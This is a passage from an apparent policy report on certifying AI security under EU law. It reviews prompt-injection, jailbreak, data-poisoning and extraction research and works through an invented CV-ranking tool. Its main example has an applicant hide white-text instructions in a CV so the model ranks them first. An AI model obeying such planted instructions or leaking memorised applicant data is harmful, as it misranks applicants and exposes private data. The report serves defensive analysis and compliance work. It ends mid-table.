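A security certificate is only as informative as the tests behind it. Tests can answer most of a buyer's questions about conventional functions such as encryption, but tests of a model's resistance to attack mainly provide evidence about the attacks the testers tried. Some mathematical methods rule out a whole class of attacks, but the classes are narrow.

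### Testing a function and testing a model

An auditor can check in an afternoon whether the essay grader encrypts stored essays, by copying the database and trying to read it without the key. A programmer wrote the encryption routine, and it treats every essay the same way, so a few checks support a conclusion about future essays too.

An AI grader's response to a hidden instruction depends on the model's parameters, often billions of them, and a small change in wording can alter it. An auditor may try a thousand hidden instructions, find that none raises a mark, and still learn little about whether the next one will.

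Random sampling can help estimate how often a system makes ordinary mistakes. Suppose the auditor draws 300 essays at random and the grader handles all of them correctly. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the grader errs on fewer than 1% of similar essays. But attackers don't choose inputs at random. A pupil can keep searching for a rare wording that the grader mishandles and then share it with the whole class.

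Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets into the confidential instructions of a language model application and compared nine set-ups, one with no defence, in more than 20,000 attacks. Every individual defence that relied on a model leaked secrets within 300 rounds of ten attacks, although some had looked strong after 25 rounds. A fixed rule in ordinary code, which blocked any answer containing text from the instructions, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

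This is a strong result for the fixed rule, but the researchers' scoring, like the rule, searched for exact text, so both could have missed a secret disclosed in altered form. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. The approach is also limited because a simple rule can detect a known password but not an undeserved mark.

### How defences performed in recent experiments

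Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its safety rules). The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defence, the success rate was 2% for a fixed set of attacks and 96% for adapted ones.

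Nasr and colleagues conclude that passing a test shows only that the test failed to break a defence, not that the defence is robust. Certifiers therefore have reason not to rely on a published list of hostile essays. Developers would train their graders on the list, and a good score would soon show little more than that they had done so.

Defences have improved since then. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from another model built to find them. In an exercise with scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of the training, fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had devised for an earlier public competition, except one that the researchers attributed to a grading error. On the hardest attacks that OpenAI had held back, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. OpenAI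 was testing its own product, but it published the weaker results as well.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for the limits of such defences in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 scenarios in which a model carried out a task for a user and read a text containing an attacker's instruction. They tested seven models and allowed up to 320 attack attempts per scenario. The most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the strongest attacker in 66 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10, and three models with freely downloadable parameters each did so in one.

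These figures may overstate the danger in practice. The attacker instructed the models to take harmless but irrelevant actions, which a model may refuse less readily than harmful ones. The researchers also switched off the Gemini models' outside defences, such as safety filters. Even so, the results show that a model with an excellent record in earlier tests can fail against a more capable attacker.

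Poisoning is also hard to test for, because a poisoned model can behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested 72 language models of four sizes, each trained on data that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

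An auditor who read one in every thousand training documents would have a 22% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents, and would then have to recognise it. Automatic filters can search every document, but they are not reliable either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that none of 11 methods for cleaning training data consistently removed one kind of poisoning, even when the defenders knew how it worked. The paper recommends combining checks on where data came from with audits of the finished model.

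### Guarantees against small changes to an input

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a model's answer will stay the same as long as changes to the input remain below a calculated size. Despite the name, no certification body is involved. In randomised smoothing, a common method, the system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, has the model classify them all and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer is clearly more frequent than any other, a small deliberate change to the input cannot alter the result.

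*RRISE* (2026) gives the formula for the largest change that the guarantee covers:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer. The estimate p must be above one half, and the function Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose the essay grader includes a component that reads handwritten candidate numbers, with each digit given as an image of 28 by 28 pixels whose brightness ranges from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. An attacker could alter every pixel by about 2% of the full brightness range and the component would still read the same digit. This guarantee holds for any method of attack, but only with high probability, because the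 system estimates p from a sample.

The guarantee does not cover a single pixel that turns from white to black, because that change has a size of 1. The formula therefore cannot rule out that a speck of ink would fool the component. This way of measuring change also doesn't suit an essay to which a pupil has added a hidden sentence.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out a more basic limit in *Position*, which is that the guarantee concerns whether the answer would change, not whether it is right. If the component misreads a 7 as a 1, the method may certify the misreading. The method also cannot show whether someone altered the image before the component received it, or protect against hidden triggers from poisoned training data or theft of the model. Cullen and colleagues argue that such guarantees may create a false sense of security.

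Protection against larger changes reduces accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With one method from 2020, the share of images that a model was guaranteed to classify correctly fell from 69.8% to 29.2% as the permitted change grew sixfold.

The method can also be slow. *RRISE* reports that researchers used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, so certifying 50,000 images took more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time. Newer methods are faster, but the extra computation would still matter for a system that must answer immediately.

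### Guarantees for training data

Differential privacy limits how much any one record in the training data can affect the finished model. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the definition:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

D₁ and D₂ are datasets that differ in one record, M is the training procedure, and S is any set of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely the record can make a result, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) allows for a small probability that this limit fails.

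Google used the method for VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. The protected record is a passage of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments).

Suppose the seller trained its grader with the same guarantee. Even if a pupil's essay had never been in the training data, an outsider might have a one-in-a-million chance of getting the model to produce a certain sentence about the pupil's illness. If the essay was there, in a single passage, the chance could be at most e² times as high, or about 7.4 in a million.

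This guarantee weakens quickly when text repeats. Google's training data contained some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. The multiplier for seven copies is e¹⁴, about 1.2 million. That would put the upper limit in the example above 100%, so the guarantee would exclude nothing. A seller would need to remove duplicates or define the protected record as everything from one pupil.

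The practical results were better than this worst case. Google tested about a million samples of training text and found no sign that VaultGemma had memorised any, while every earlier and later Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some. But the protection made the model less useful. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, against 40% for an unprotected Gemma model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues liken its overall usefulness to that of unprotected models from about five years earlier.

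Differential privacy helps certifiers because they can check the training procedure and its calculations without having to anticipate every possible extraction attack. The guarantee covers only what a model reveals about its training data. It would not stop a hidden instruction from changing a pupil's mark, or protect an essay that a pupil submits after the model is trained.

### When a model changes after certification

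Retraining the grader each summer can make its certificate out of date, because the new essays may include poisoned examples or undo a defence that worked the year before. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a hidden trigger, so retraining can also help, and only new tests can show which has happened.

A certificate based on tests against older attackers can also become misleading as soon as a stronger model is available, even if the certified model hasn't changed. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack from three older Gemini models in up to 150 tries per scenario, but only 87% of attacks from another copy of itself.

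Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) wrote in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for ENISA, that high-risk systems that keep learning would need continuous checks of their data, continuous monitoring and, if necessary, "continuous certification". They considered this possible in principle but still a matter for research. ETSI's newer specification for continuous conformity assessment offers a method.

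A workable scheme could combine several measures:

- The certificate identifies the exact model version, for example by a cryptographic hash, and lapses when the seller replaces that version without the agreed tests.
- After each retraining, the seller runs the old tests again to find any loss of resistance. An independent tester then spends a set amount of time looking for new weaknesses.
- The tester repeats the search at fixed intervals even if the model has not changed, because attackers have.

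In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) plan to update their public attack competition every quarter for research, because fixed sets of attacks soon become obsolete. Quarterly tests by outside experts would be expensive for a small company, so certifiers might require them only for systems that can cause serious harm.

If the grader runs on another company's model over the internet, that company may change the model without telling the seller. The seller should have a contract that lets it keep using a tested version, or at least requires notice before a change.

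### When a system combines several parts

Suppose the grader runs on a certified cloud service and its program is also certified, but the language model inside it is not. The two certificates do not show that the grader as a whole is secure. The program's certificate may rest on the assumption that only teachers change marks, which is false once the seller allows the model to write marks directly into pupils' records.

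Guarantees about data have the same weakness. The seller could use differential privacy when it adapts a pre-trained model to pupils' essays, but Sinha and colleagues warn that such a model is "private" only with respect to the data from that last stage. If the original developer trained the model on a former pupil's blog, it could still repeat passages from the blog.

A system can also be safer than its weakest part. The experiments by OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly tested models without the filters and access limits of a finished product. When Deep and colleagues combined all their defences except the fixed output rule, 23 of 5,000 attacks obtained a fragment of the confidential instructions, and none did once they added the rule. For the grader, requiring a teacher to approve each mark might matter more than further improving the model.

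ENISA's feasibility study called for products whose certificates can be combined. For this to work, each certificate would have to list the conditions it depends on, such as who may write to the database. The seller would then show that the assembled grader meets those conditions, and an independent tester would attack the whole system, from the essay to the recorded mark. Where possible, ordinary code should guard against the most serious consequences, for instance by limiting which files the model can open.

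This approach still requires someone to take responsibility for the whole system. The AI Act gives that responsibility to the provider, who cannot pass it on by pointing to a supplier's certificate.

### The lack of agreed pass marks

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises Article 15 of the AI Act for setting general objectives without metrics or acceptable thresholds. A legislator could write in a figure such as "95% resistance", but the figure would mean little without a description of the test. Kurakin and colleagues obtained very different results for the same model, Gemini 4 Argon:

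| Attacking model | What the attacker could see | Tries per scenario | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not the defending model's reasoning | Up to 150 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | The defending model's reasoning | Up to 150 | 92% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not the defending model's reasoning | Up to 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not the defending model's reasoning | Up to 320 | 66% |

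With a pass mark of 90%, the model would pass the first two tests and fail the others.

An attacker who can keep trying can still be likely to succeed when the success rate per attempt is low. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, someone who tried 200 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

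Testers must also decide what counts as a success. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if it achieved its goal and stayed hidden from the user. An automated judge scored concealment out of ten, and the organisers chose the passing score from experience with earlier competitions, without testing it on the new data. A different passing score might have changed the success rates.

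Researchers have proposed ways to set a pass mark openly. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) suggests that the provider declare and justify a threshold, subject to a minimum:

required rate = max(minimum, claimed rate − tolerated loss)

If the seller claims that its grader resists 97% of attacks and tolerates a loss of two percentage points, the grader must reach 95%. If the seller claims only 80%, a minimum of 90% would apply instead. The formula prevents a seller from passing by promising very little. The minimum would have to come from a published benchmark or a harmonised standard, because the formula doesn't set it. The acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 might eventually provide one.

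*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) starts with an acceptable failure rate and uses a published sampling procedure to test whether the system stays below it. Another body can repeat the procedure to confirm or refute the certificate. This would make audits much more consistent, and it works well for accuracy and accidental errors. Testing resistance to attack would also require a determined search by skilled testers, because a system that grades 300 randomly chosen essays correctly could still be fooled by one written to trick it.

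A useful pass threshold for the grader would therefore specify the attacker's tools and knowledge, the number of tries, what counts as success and the permitted failure rate. For example, the grader might pass if hidden text raises the mark of at most two of 100 test essays when a named attacking system has 150 tries at each essay and sees only the final mark. Two laboratories applying this rule could reach similar results. However, setting the limit at two requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which laboratories should not make alone.

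### What has changed since ENISA's 2023 analysis

Bezombes and colleagues examined existing and planned standards while the AI Act was still a draft. They reasoned that AI is essentially software, so general security standards could cover much of it if organisations had guidance on how to apply them. Later experiments support this for the code around a model, but much less for the model itself. Standards bodies have since filled some of the gaps that ENISA identified:

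| Gap in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guidance on applying security standards to AI | Largely filled by ETSI's implementation guide and ISO/IEC 27090 |
| Tracing data and AI components through their life cycle | Partly filled: ETSI EN 304 223 requires an inventory of assets and records of public training data, but is voluntary |
| Metrics and testing procedures suited to machine learning | Still open: prEN 18282 has a clause on testing but remains a draft |
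| Defences too immature to standardise, especially against poisoning and adversarial examples | Partly filled: some defences work much better, but none is reliable against every attacker |
| Competence of the people who audit and test AI | Partly filled: ISO/IEC 42006 covers auditors of AI management systems, not testers of models |

The lack of pass marks is more serious because of the gap in testers' competence. Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers, between them, succeeded in every scenario of a selected set, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. A laboratory without skilled attackers could therefore follow a good procedure and still certify a grader that a determined pupil would fool.

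## A worked example: a recruitment tool built on a language model

The case in this section is invented. The seller, a company with 20 employees and a modest turnover, plans to launch a tool in January 2028 that ranks job applicants from their CVs. It trained a small language model on public text and then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 40,000 past applications from various employers. The model runs on cloud servers that the seller rents. Recruiters log in through a browser, upload the CVs for a vacancy and receive a ranked list. They can also type questions about the applicants, such as which of them speak Polish. The seller does not plan to retrain the model. Its first customer is a private employer that gets up to 500 applications for a vacancy.

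The AI Act's high-risk duties and the Cyber Resilience Act will both apply by the launch date. Suppose the seller starts preparing in December 2026, with the standards and certificates available then.

### Who is responsible for what

The employer is the controller for its applicants' data because it decides why and how to rank them. The seller is a processor when it ranks them on the employer's behalf, but it is a controller for the fine-tuning because it chose to use past applications to build its own product.

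| Rules | Seller | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, current applications | Processor | Controller |
| GDPR, fine-tuning on past applications | Controller | No role |
| AI Act | Provider | Deployer |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developer, system operator and data custodian for the training data | Its recruiters are end-users |

The seller is a system operator as well as a developer because ETSI's definition of a system operator includes businesses that deploy an AI system for other organisations under a contract.

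The tool is very probably a high-risk AI system. Annex III of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's information site on the Act, gives a CV ranking tool as an example of a high-risk system, even though recruiters can override its results. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* warns employers that human involvement alone does not change the classification.

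The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The Service Desk's examples include a tool that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database. The seller's tool might qualify without the ranking, but ranking is the feature the seller wants to sell. A system that profiles people cannot qualify, and scoring applicants on their personal data looks very much like profiling.

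These examples come from draft guidelines of May 2026 and may change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### Whether a cloud-hosted tool is a "product with digital elements"

Under Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk system can meet the cybersecurity requirement through the Cyber Resilience Act only if it falls within that law's scope. The seller's tool is outside that scope as long as recruiters use it only through a browser.

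The Cyber Resilience Act covers remote data processing only as part of a product. This left some doubt about whether it covers hosted tools, because they are also software that customers pay for. The European Commission's March draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) added to the doubt by referring to making software available "for download or remote access", which suggested that the Act might cover a tool that customers only open in a browser.

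The final guidance of July 2026 is clearer. According to Orrick, users must receive the software, for instance by downloading or installing it, so that they can operate it on their side. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* reports that the law does not cover a standalone web app that people only access through a browser. An independent summary, cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, explains that the test is where the software runs.

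Only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act support the Commission's reading, because they exclude websites that do not support a product's functionality.

The result would be reversed if the seller released a phone app that sent CVs to its servers and displayed the ranking. The app would then be a product, and the hosted model would be its remote data processing. The recitals of the European Union's law give a similar example of a mobile app that needs a database provided by the manufacturer's own service. The seller could therefore open the Article 42(3) route by offering an app, but it would also take on all the duties of a manufacturer.

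Without an app, the seller has no Cyber Resilience Act duties for the tool. The NIS2 Directive applies to cloud services but generally covers only providers of at least medium size, so this company is too small. None of the other routes to a presumption of conformity is open to the company yet, so it must use its own evidence to show that it complies.

### A CV with hidden instructions

An applicant adds a line of white text to a CV, telling the model that this candidate meets every requirement and belongs at the top of the ranking. The employer interviews only the first five people. If the trick works, the applicant gets an interview and whoever would have been fifth loses one.

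| Rules | What they ask | Evidence for an examiner | What stays to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Measures that suit the risk to applicants, and regular tests of those measures | A risk assessment that covers hidden text, dated test results and a record of fixes | Whether a false ranking is a security matter, and how much testing the risk justifies |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks | Tests of the released version, a filter, alerts and a procedure for repeating a ranking | How often an attack may succeed |
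| ETSI EN 304 223 | Resistance to adversarial attacks, checks and sanitisation of inputs, and logs | The filter's settings, test results and sample logs | How strong the resistance must be |
| GDPR certificate, such as Europrivacy | A risk assessment, and a penetration test if the assessment shows a need for one | The assessment, the tester's report and a record of fixes | Whether the tester must try hidden instructions |

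The most specific of these demands is sanitisation, which ETSI defines as cleaning and validating data or inputs to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. The seller could convert every CV to an image and let the model read only the text a person could see. An auditor could check this in a few minutes by uploading a CV with white text on a white background. But the conversion would not stop an instruction in visible text, such as a sentence in the personal statement addressed to "any system assessing this application".

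If the seller relies on recruiters to notice an applicant who doesn't deserve first place, ETSI requires technical measures that make their oversight effective. For example, the tool could flag any file that contains hidden text. Even then, a recruiter who reads only the top five CVs can catch a bad applicant who was ranked too high but will probably never see a good one who dropped to sixth.

To measure the risk, the seller could rank 200 invented CVs twice, once unaltered and once with an instruction added. Suppose the instruction lifts six of them into the top five, a success rate of 3%. If ten applicants for a vacancy each had an independent 3% chance of succeeding this way, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. An examiner could verify both figures, but none of the four sets of rules specifies whether either is acceptable.

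### A user who extracts past applicants' data

A recruiter asks the tool about a current applicant and notices a stranger's phone number in the answer. The recruiter keeps asking out of curiosity, and after several hundred questions the model repeats a passage in which a past applicant explains a long illness.

| Rules | What they ask | Evidence for an examiner | What stays to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
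| GDPR, Articles 5 and 32 | Appropriate security for past applications, which the seller must be able to demonstrate | Records of who ran extraction tests, when, how extensively and with what results | How many attempts are enough, and how much risk may remain |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Where appropriate, measures against confidentiality attacks | Extraction tests of the released version, filters on answers and alerts for unusual questioning | Whether a recruiter with a valid login is an "unauthorised" third party |
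| ETSI EN 304 223 | Protection of training data against unauthorised access, and controls on attacks through an API | Access settings, limits on the number of queries and, as a recommendation, tests of outputs | How strict the limits must be |
| GDPR certificate, such as Europrivacy | An assessment of the risk of disclosure | The assessment, test results and a scope that includes the fine-tuning | Which extraction tests to run |

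ETSI's requirement applies directly only if the seller offers customers an API, an interface through which other software can use the tool. But a limit on queries makes just as much sense for questions typed in a browser.

ETSI also requires developers to keep non-public training data only in their training and development environments. An auditor can easily search the live servers for copies of the 40,000 applications. A model that can reproduce applications also brings training data into the live system, but a file search would miss it.

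The seller might obtain a GDPR certificate whose scope is limited to hosting the tool and ranking applicants, which it does as a processor. That certificate would not cover the fine-tuning, which the seller does as a controller, so it would not be evidence that the seller complied with the GDPR when handling the past applicants' data that leaked.

The seller can apply two of the best defences before training. One is to remove names and contact details, which are not needed for ranking. The other is to remove duplicate CVs, because people often send the same CV to many employers and a model is more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly in its training data.

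The seller could then test for leaks by adding 50 invented applications, each with a unique story, to the training data. After training, testers would try to get the model to repeat the stories. Some of the invented applications should appear several times in the data, because a test with single copies could understate the risk to a real applicant whose application was duplicated without the seller noticing. If the testers recovered none of the stories in 20,000 questions, the seller would have good evidence, but not proof, that a more skilled questioner would also fail.

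### If the seller retrains the model every month

If the seller retrains the model each month on its customers' latest applications and hiring decisions, it becomes a controller for that use of the data. The employer and the seller may be joint controllers if they decide together to improve the model in this way. Details from a March application could appear in the model's answers in April, so the seller needs to repeat the extraction tests for every version.

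Data poisoning also becomes a realistic threat, because anyone who applies for a job can now add to the training data. A group of applicants could put the same unusual phrase in strong CVs, hoping the model would learn to reward it. In the original case, the seller could reasonably have concluded that new applications posed no poisoning risk.

A successful hidden instruction could have lasting effects too. If it gets an applicant an interview and then the job, the seller's data will record that CV as a good one, and the model may learn to favour similar CVs. Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Monthly retraining may not strictly count as "continuing to learn", since each version stays fixed until the next, but the seller would be wise to assume that it does.

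ETSI requires developers to repeat the checks and sanitisation when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. As the system operator, the seller must also tell recruiters before each update.

The seller should describe the retraining process and its test limits in the original documentation to have the best chance of avoiding a new AI Act conformity assessment every month. A GDPR certificate could span 36 versions of the model, so the seller and the certification body would need to agree in advance which changes require a new examination.

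### If the base model comes from another company

If the seller adapts another company's model, it is still the provider of the recruitment tool and has to make the tool resist hidden instructions. It also has to consider model poisoning, because it did not train the base model and may know little about its training data.

In this variant, ETSI requires the seller to assess the AI-specific risks of the base model and evaluate it again, even if the other company has published its own results. If the model is poorly documented or secured, the seller must justify its use in writing and share the justification with the recruiters. The seller must also manage the risk from functions it does not need. For example, if a general-purpose model can interpret photographs, the seller could switch that function off so that the model cannot follow instructions hidden in an applicant's portrait.

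To check for extraction, the seller can test whether the model reproduces passages from its 40,000 applications, but the seller usually has no list of the data the base model was trained on earlier. For that data, it would have to rely partly on the other company's documentation and on filters that block personal details from any source.

If the seller downloads the base model, the CVs stay on the seller's rented servers. If the seller instead sends the CVs to the other company's servers, that company will normally be a further processor, and the applicants will also depend on its security.

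If the seller released the phone app, its use of another company's hosted model would also matter under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed and developed the software or someone did so on its behalf. A general-purpose model that another company built for the whole market would probably not meet this condition. The seller would still have to make sure that relying on the model did not make the app insecure.

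### If the employer installs the tool on its own machines

In this variant, the tool is a product with digital elements, so the seller has a manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act but can also use the Article 42(3) route. A recruitment tool is not among that Act's important or critical products, so the seller can still assess it without an outside body.

The Commission's guidance makes some of these duties stricter than they first appear. Orrick reports that a manufacturer may not judge risks by its own risk tolerance, its commercial strategy or cost, whereas the ETSI standard lets system operators consider both cost and risk tolerance. If available measures cannot adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For instance, if CVs with hidden instructions kept reaching the top five, the seller might have to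 replace the ranking with unranked summaries. The seller must also regularly review whether new threats require new tests, rather than simply run the same 200 CVs through the tool every year.

Customised versions could add to the work. Orrick explains that software variants with different components, configurations or functions count as distinct products. Manufacturers can reuse a risk assessment across a product family only if the differences do not affect security. If the seller fine-tuned a separate model on each employer's past applications, it could probably reuse its analysis of the login system, but it could not safely reuse its extraction tests, because each model would have learned from different people's data.

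The GDPR roles change as well. As with an installed essay grader, the seller is no longer a processor for current applications, so the employer has to secure them itself and would need its own GDPR certificate for the ranking. Under the ETSI standard, the employer becomes a system operator. It must test the tool with the seller's support before using it, and keep logs of what the system and its users do.

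Extraction is harder to prevent when the employer installs the model. The employer has the model file, so a technically skilled employee can copy it and query it for weeks without hitting a query limit or alerting the seller. If past applicants' data can still be recovered from the model, the seller is also giving those data to every customer that installs it. A model that passed the European Data Protection Board's anonymity test on the seller's servers might fail it once distributed. Removing personal details before training therefore matters even more for the installed version than for the hosted one.

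## The argument that AI systems now have a clear security baseline

The case for saying that AI systems now have a clear security baseline combines claims from standards bodies, regulators and industry. It has five premises:

1. Standards and certification schemes now set specific requirements for AI security.
2. Meeting those requirements is evidence of appropriate security under the GDPR, because they record the state of the art.
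3. The requirements cover the attacks that matter.
4. An outsider can check whether a company meets them.
5. The standards and schemes are available, and companies use them.

The conclusion is that AI systems have a clear security baseline.

Each premise is true of at least one document. For example, EUCC laboratories follow a common method of checking, and anyone can download the ETSI standard. But the conclusion follows only if all five premises are true of the same document, or of several that a company can apply together. Supporters would probably rely on several documents, since CEN and CENELEC expect providers to combine prEN 18282 with other standards.

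### Specific requirements

ETSI's EN 304 223 is the best support for the first premise. In Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for it and co-wrote ENISA's 2023 analysis of gaps in AI standards, calls the standard an important step towards "a common, rigorous foundation". Some of the standard's rules are exact. For instance, a company that retires a model must involve whoever looks after the data and securely delete the applicable data and configuration details.

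In *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), ENISA's Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts, asked the agency to provide security baselines for AI. The group wrote in June 2025, two months after ETSI had published almost the same provisions as a technical specification, which suggests that it did not consider the matter settled. Its opinion is not ENISA's official position.

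The Advisory Group proposed different baselines for different types of AI system, organisation and field of use, with measurable targets and tools for finding gaps. ETSI has one set of provisions for everyone and no targets for how a model should perform under attack.

ETSI could reply that a general standard is the right place to start, because an essay grader and a medical device both need an inventory of assets, limits on access and a plan for incidents, and more detailed documents can follow. This is a good answer for records, plans and settings, but a general standard does not specify how many hidden instructions an essay grader must resist. The first premise is therefore true of what a company must document and configure, but not of how its model must behave.

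### Standards as a record of the state of the art

A published standard can help a court establish what the state of the art was. It is better evidence than a company's own view of what was normal at the time, because neither party wrote it for the dispute and many experts had to agree on the text.

The main difficulty is that agreeing on a standard takes time. Porcedda reads "state of the art" as the most advanced technology available, whereas a committee can standardise only what its members already accept. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the European Commission wants to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four. Prompt injection got its name in 2022, and at the current six-year average, a standard begun that year would appear in 2028.

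Standards bodies can work quickly. ETSI turned the British code into a European Standard in only about ten months, largely by keeping its general wording. General wording goes out of date slowly because it doesn't require particular techniques, but this also means that complying with it proves less about a company.

Conformity with a standard is therefore useful evidence that a company took known precautions, but weaker evidence that it did enough, because what is enough depends on the risk to the people whose data it holds.

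### Whose risk the standards measure

The GDPR focuses on risks to people, while ETSI lets system operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance. The two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same system.

Suppose the seller of the essay grader hosts it for schools, and so counts as a system operator. It estimates a 2% chance each year that the model will reveal a pupil's essay about an illness. It expects such an incident to cost it €50,000 in lost contracts, so its expected loss is €1,000 a year. A filter that would prevent nearly all such leaks costs €8,000 a year. If the seller considered only its own finances, it would not buy the filter. Under the GDPR, the seller may still consider the filter's cost, but it must weigh that cost against the harm to a child whose classmates find out about the illness, and the €50,000 does not include that harm.

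Legal liability could make the two calculations agree, as economists might argue, but only if someone notices the leak and traces it to the grader. If fines and compensation raised the cost of an incident to €500,000, the seller's expected loss would be €10,000 a year and the filter would be worth buying. If only one leak in ten were traced to the grader, the expected loss would fall back to €1,000.

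A better defence of ETSI's standard is that it gives cost and risk tolerance only as examples of what an operator should consider, so an operator can also consider harm to pupils. ETSI also reminds everyone in the supply chain that they can have data protection obligations. A company that used the standard to justify ignoring harm to its pupils would be misusing it. But an auditor who checked only for conformity might have no reason to object, since the standard does not require the operator to give that harm any particular weight.

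The draft from CEN and CENELEC contains two definitions of risk. The definition of cybersecurity risk, with its note about harm to an organisation, comes from the Cyber Resilience Act. The draft also reproduces the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity and does not mention organisations. According to a note in the draft, EU laws define the term slightly differently.

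The difference could affect which defences a provider chooses. The draft uses the term "cybersecurity risks" in the headings of its clause on deciding which risks are relevant, so a provider might apply the definition with the note about organisations. CEN and CENELEC could prevent this by adding that harm to people outside the organisation also counts.

Companies do not have to wait for a new edition. Article 35 of the GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, when processing is likely to put people at high risk. The seller could use the results in the threat analysis that ETSI requires, and record where the risk to pupils called for a stronger measure than the company would have chosen for itself. A court could then see that the seller had considered the risk to pupils, as the GDPR requires.

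### How a voluntary standard becomes binding in practice

No law requires companies to follow EN 304 223, but several parties could independently give them reasons to do so. An authority might recommend it in guidance, a city might require it in a contract, and an insurer might ask about it before offering cover. After a breach, a judge could ask why the controller had left out a simple precaution in a free European Standard. A careful lawyer would prepare for that question, although no court or authority appears to have used the standard in this way yet.

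The law limits this process. In the Bulgarian tax agency case, the Court of Justice required national courts to examine the content of security measures and their effect in practice. A court should therefore not accept conformity with a standard as sufficient, or treat every departure from one as a breach. A company that chose a different and better security measure should be able to justify its choice.

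Harmonised standards are much more closely tied to the law because they carry a presumption of conformity. Companies can comply in other ways, but a small company may have little real choice.

Consumer and industry groups disagree about how much should depend on standards. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that EU law should exclude standards from some subjects, such as the definition of fundamental rights. It also argues that legislation should be substantive enough that standards bodies do not get too much discretion in interpreting it. This concern applies directly to AI security, because engineers can measure how often a grader reveals children's health information, but deciding how often is acceptable is partly a judgement about the children's rights.

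Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argues in *The Regulation 1025/2012 is a Strong Base for European Standardisation* that the EU's existing rules on standardisation need no general revision. It would rather the Commission fix the practical problems that delay harmonised standards, which it says cause industry severe burden and cost. But both groups want the rules to take account of the Court's description of the legal status of standards.

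If a standard becomes binding in practice, companies may start to treat it as a list of boxes to tick. A calculation with invented figures shows how this would change the value of conformity as evidence:

| | Careful companies that conform | Careless companies that conform | Conforming suggests care by a factor of | Not conforming suggests carelessness by a factor of |
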